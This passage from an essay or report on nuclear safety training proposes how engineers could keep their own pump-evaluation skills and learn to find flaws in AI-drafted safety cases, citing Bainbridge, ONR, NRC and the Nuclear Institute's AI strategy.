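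Such a test could be cheap, because Bainbridge points out that even a primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process. For pump A, a trainer could give the engineer the two flow readings and the drawings, and reveal other facts only when asked. An engineer who asked to see the pipework would find the bypass missing from the drawings. The trainer would give credit for good questions as well as the right answer.

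Trainers can't write an exercise about a fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge proposed teaching general strategies and having trainees practise them on rare events that the trainer knows about but they don't. The warning signs at Davis-Besse would make a good case if the names and details were changed. Bainbridge also thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence, so exercises need to test more than whether engineers can follow the evaluation procedure.

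A junior engineer could write her own evaluation, discuss it with a senior colleague, and only then see the software's version. Thirty evaluations at eight hours each would take her 240 hours, or six working weeks, spread over a year or two. Discussing each one for an hour would take 30 hours of the senior engineer's time. Those 30 hours are probably harder to find, given the shortage of safety case specialists that Fingleton expects, but they are a good use of time that AI saves elsewhere.

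Software could also comment on the junior's draft, much as the colonoscopy tool drew trainees' attention to suspicious spots. It might flag that she had not considered the strainer. But a beginner often can't tell a good criticism from a mistaken one, so her senior colleague should see the comments too. She could move on to reviewing AI drafts once she had shown that she could find serious flaws in them. A fixed date would be easier to administer but would not show that she was ready.

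When British licensees assess whether someone is suitably qualified and experienced, they could record separately whether that person can evaluate a pump without AI and whether they can find the flaws in an AI draft, with a deadline for reassessing each skill. An engineer might have one skill without the other. An expert who has never seen a fabricated inspection record may trust a draft too readily, while a younger colleague may be good at checking citations but unable to diagnose a pump.

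The checks work only if the licensee is prepared to act when a reviewer fails one. A licensee with three qualified reviewers and a backlog will be reluctant to lose one for a month's retraining. It could make this easier by qualifying more reviewers than it needs or by sharing reviewers with other sites.

All of this costs money, and the cost may not fall as models improve. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because people so rarely have to intervene. If a drafting tool makes one serious error in 1,000 evaluations, an engineer who reviews 25 a year would have a chance to catch one about every 40 years, so nearly all her practice would come from exercises.

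### Training on offer

Nuclear-specific training in these skills is only beginning. The NRC is expanding its staff training on generative AI. Carusone wants it to cover when AI is appropriate and when human judgement must prevail. ONR ran a workshop for its sandbox partners on designing and assuring AI, and planned to share the lessons with its own staff through informal talks and a bulletin. The partners also studied AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. AMLAS suits people who build or assess a weld classifier better than it suits an engineer checking a drafted safety case.

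The Nuclear Institute's *UK Nuclear Sector AI Strategy* proposes a larger programme, so far only in outline. The AI4Nuclear group at the institute, a British professional body, proposes a competency framework for the whole sector, with roles such as AI assurance engineer, along with professional accreditation, an AI skills programme and leadership training. It also proposes ways for staff to report cases where AI output conflicts with their own judgement. A licensee could use those reports as teaching material, since each would describe a disagreement between an engineer and the software and, eventually, show which was right.

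Taking a course on AI doesn't guarantee that people will resist its mistakes. The doctors in Pakistan who scored worse when ChatGPT gave them wrong advice had all taken one. Courses for nuclear engineers should test them on flawed drafts before the course, after it, and again six months later. Attendance figures are easier to collect but wouldn't show whether the engineers had become better at finding errors.

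The same strategy envisages a new operating model with "proportionally fewer human resources" for safety case development and safety management. That could be compatible with better training if the industry grows fast enough to still need all its engineers. But if a licensee cut a safety case team from 12 people to six because AI had halved the work, the six would have no spare time to practise without the software, teach juniors or sit competence checks. The licensee would have to count those hours in the workload before deciding how many people it needed.
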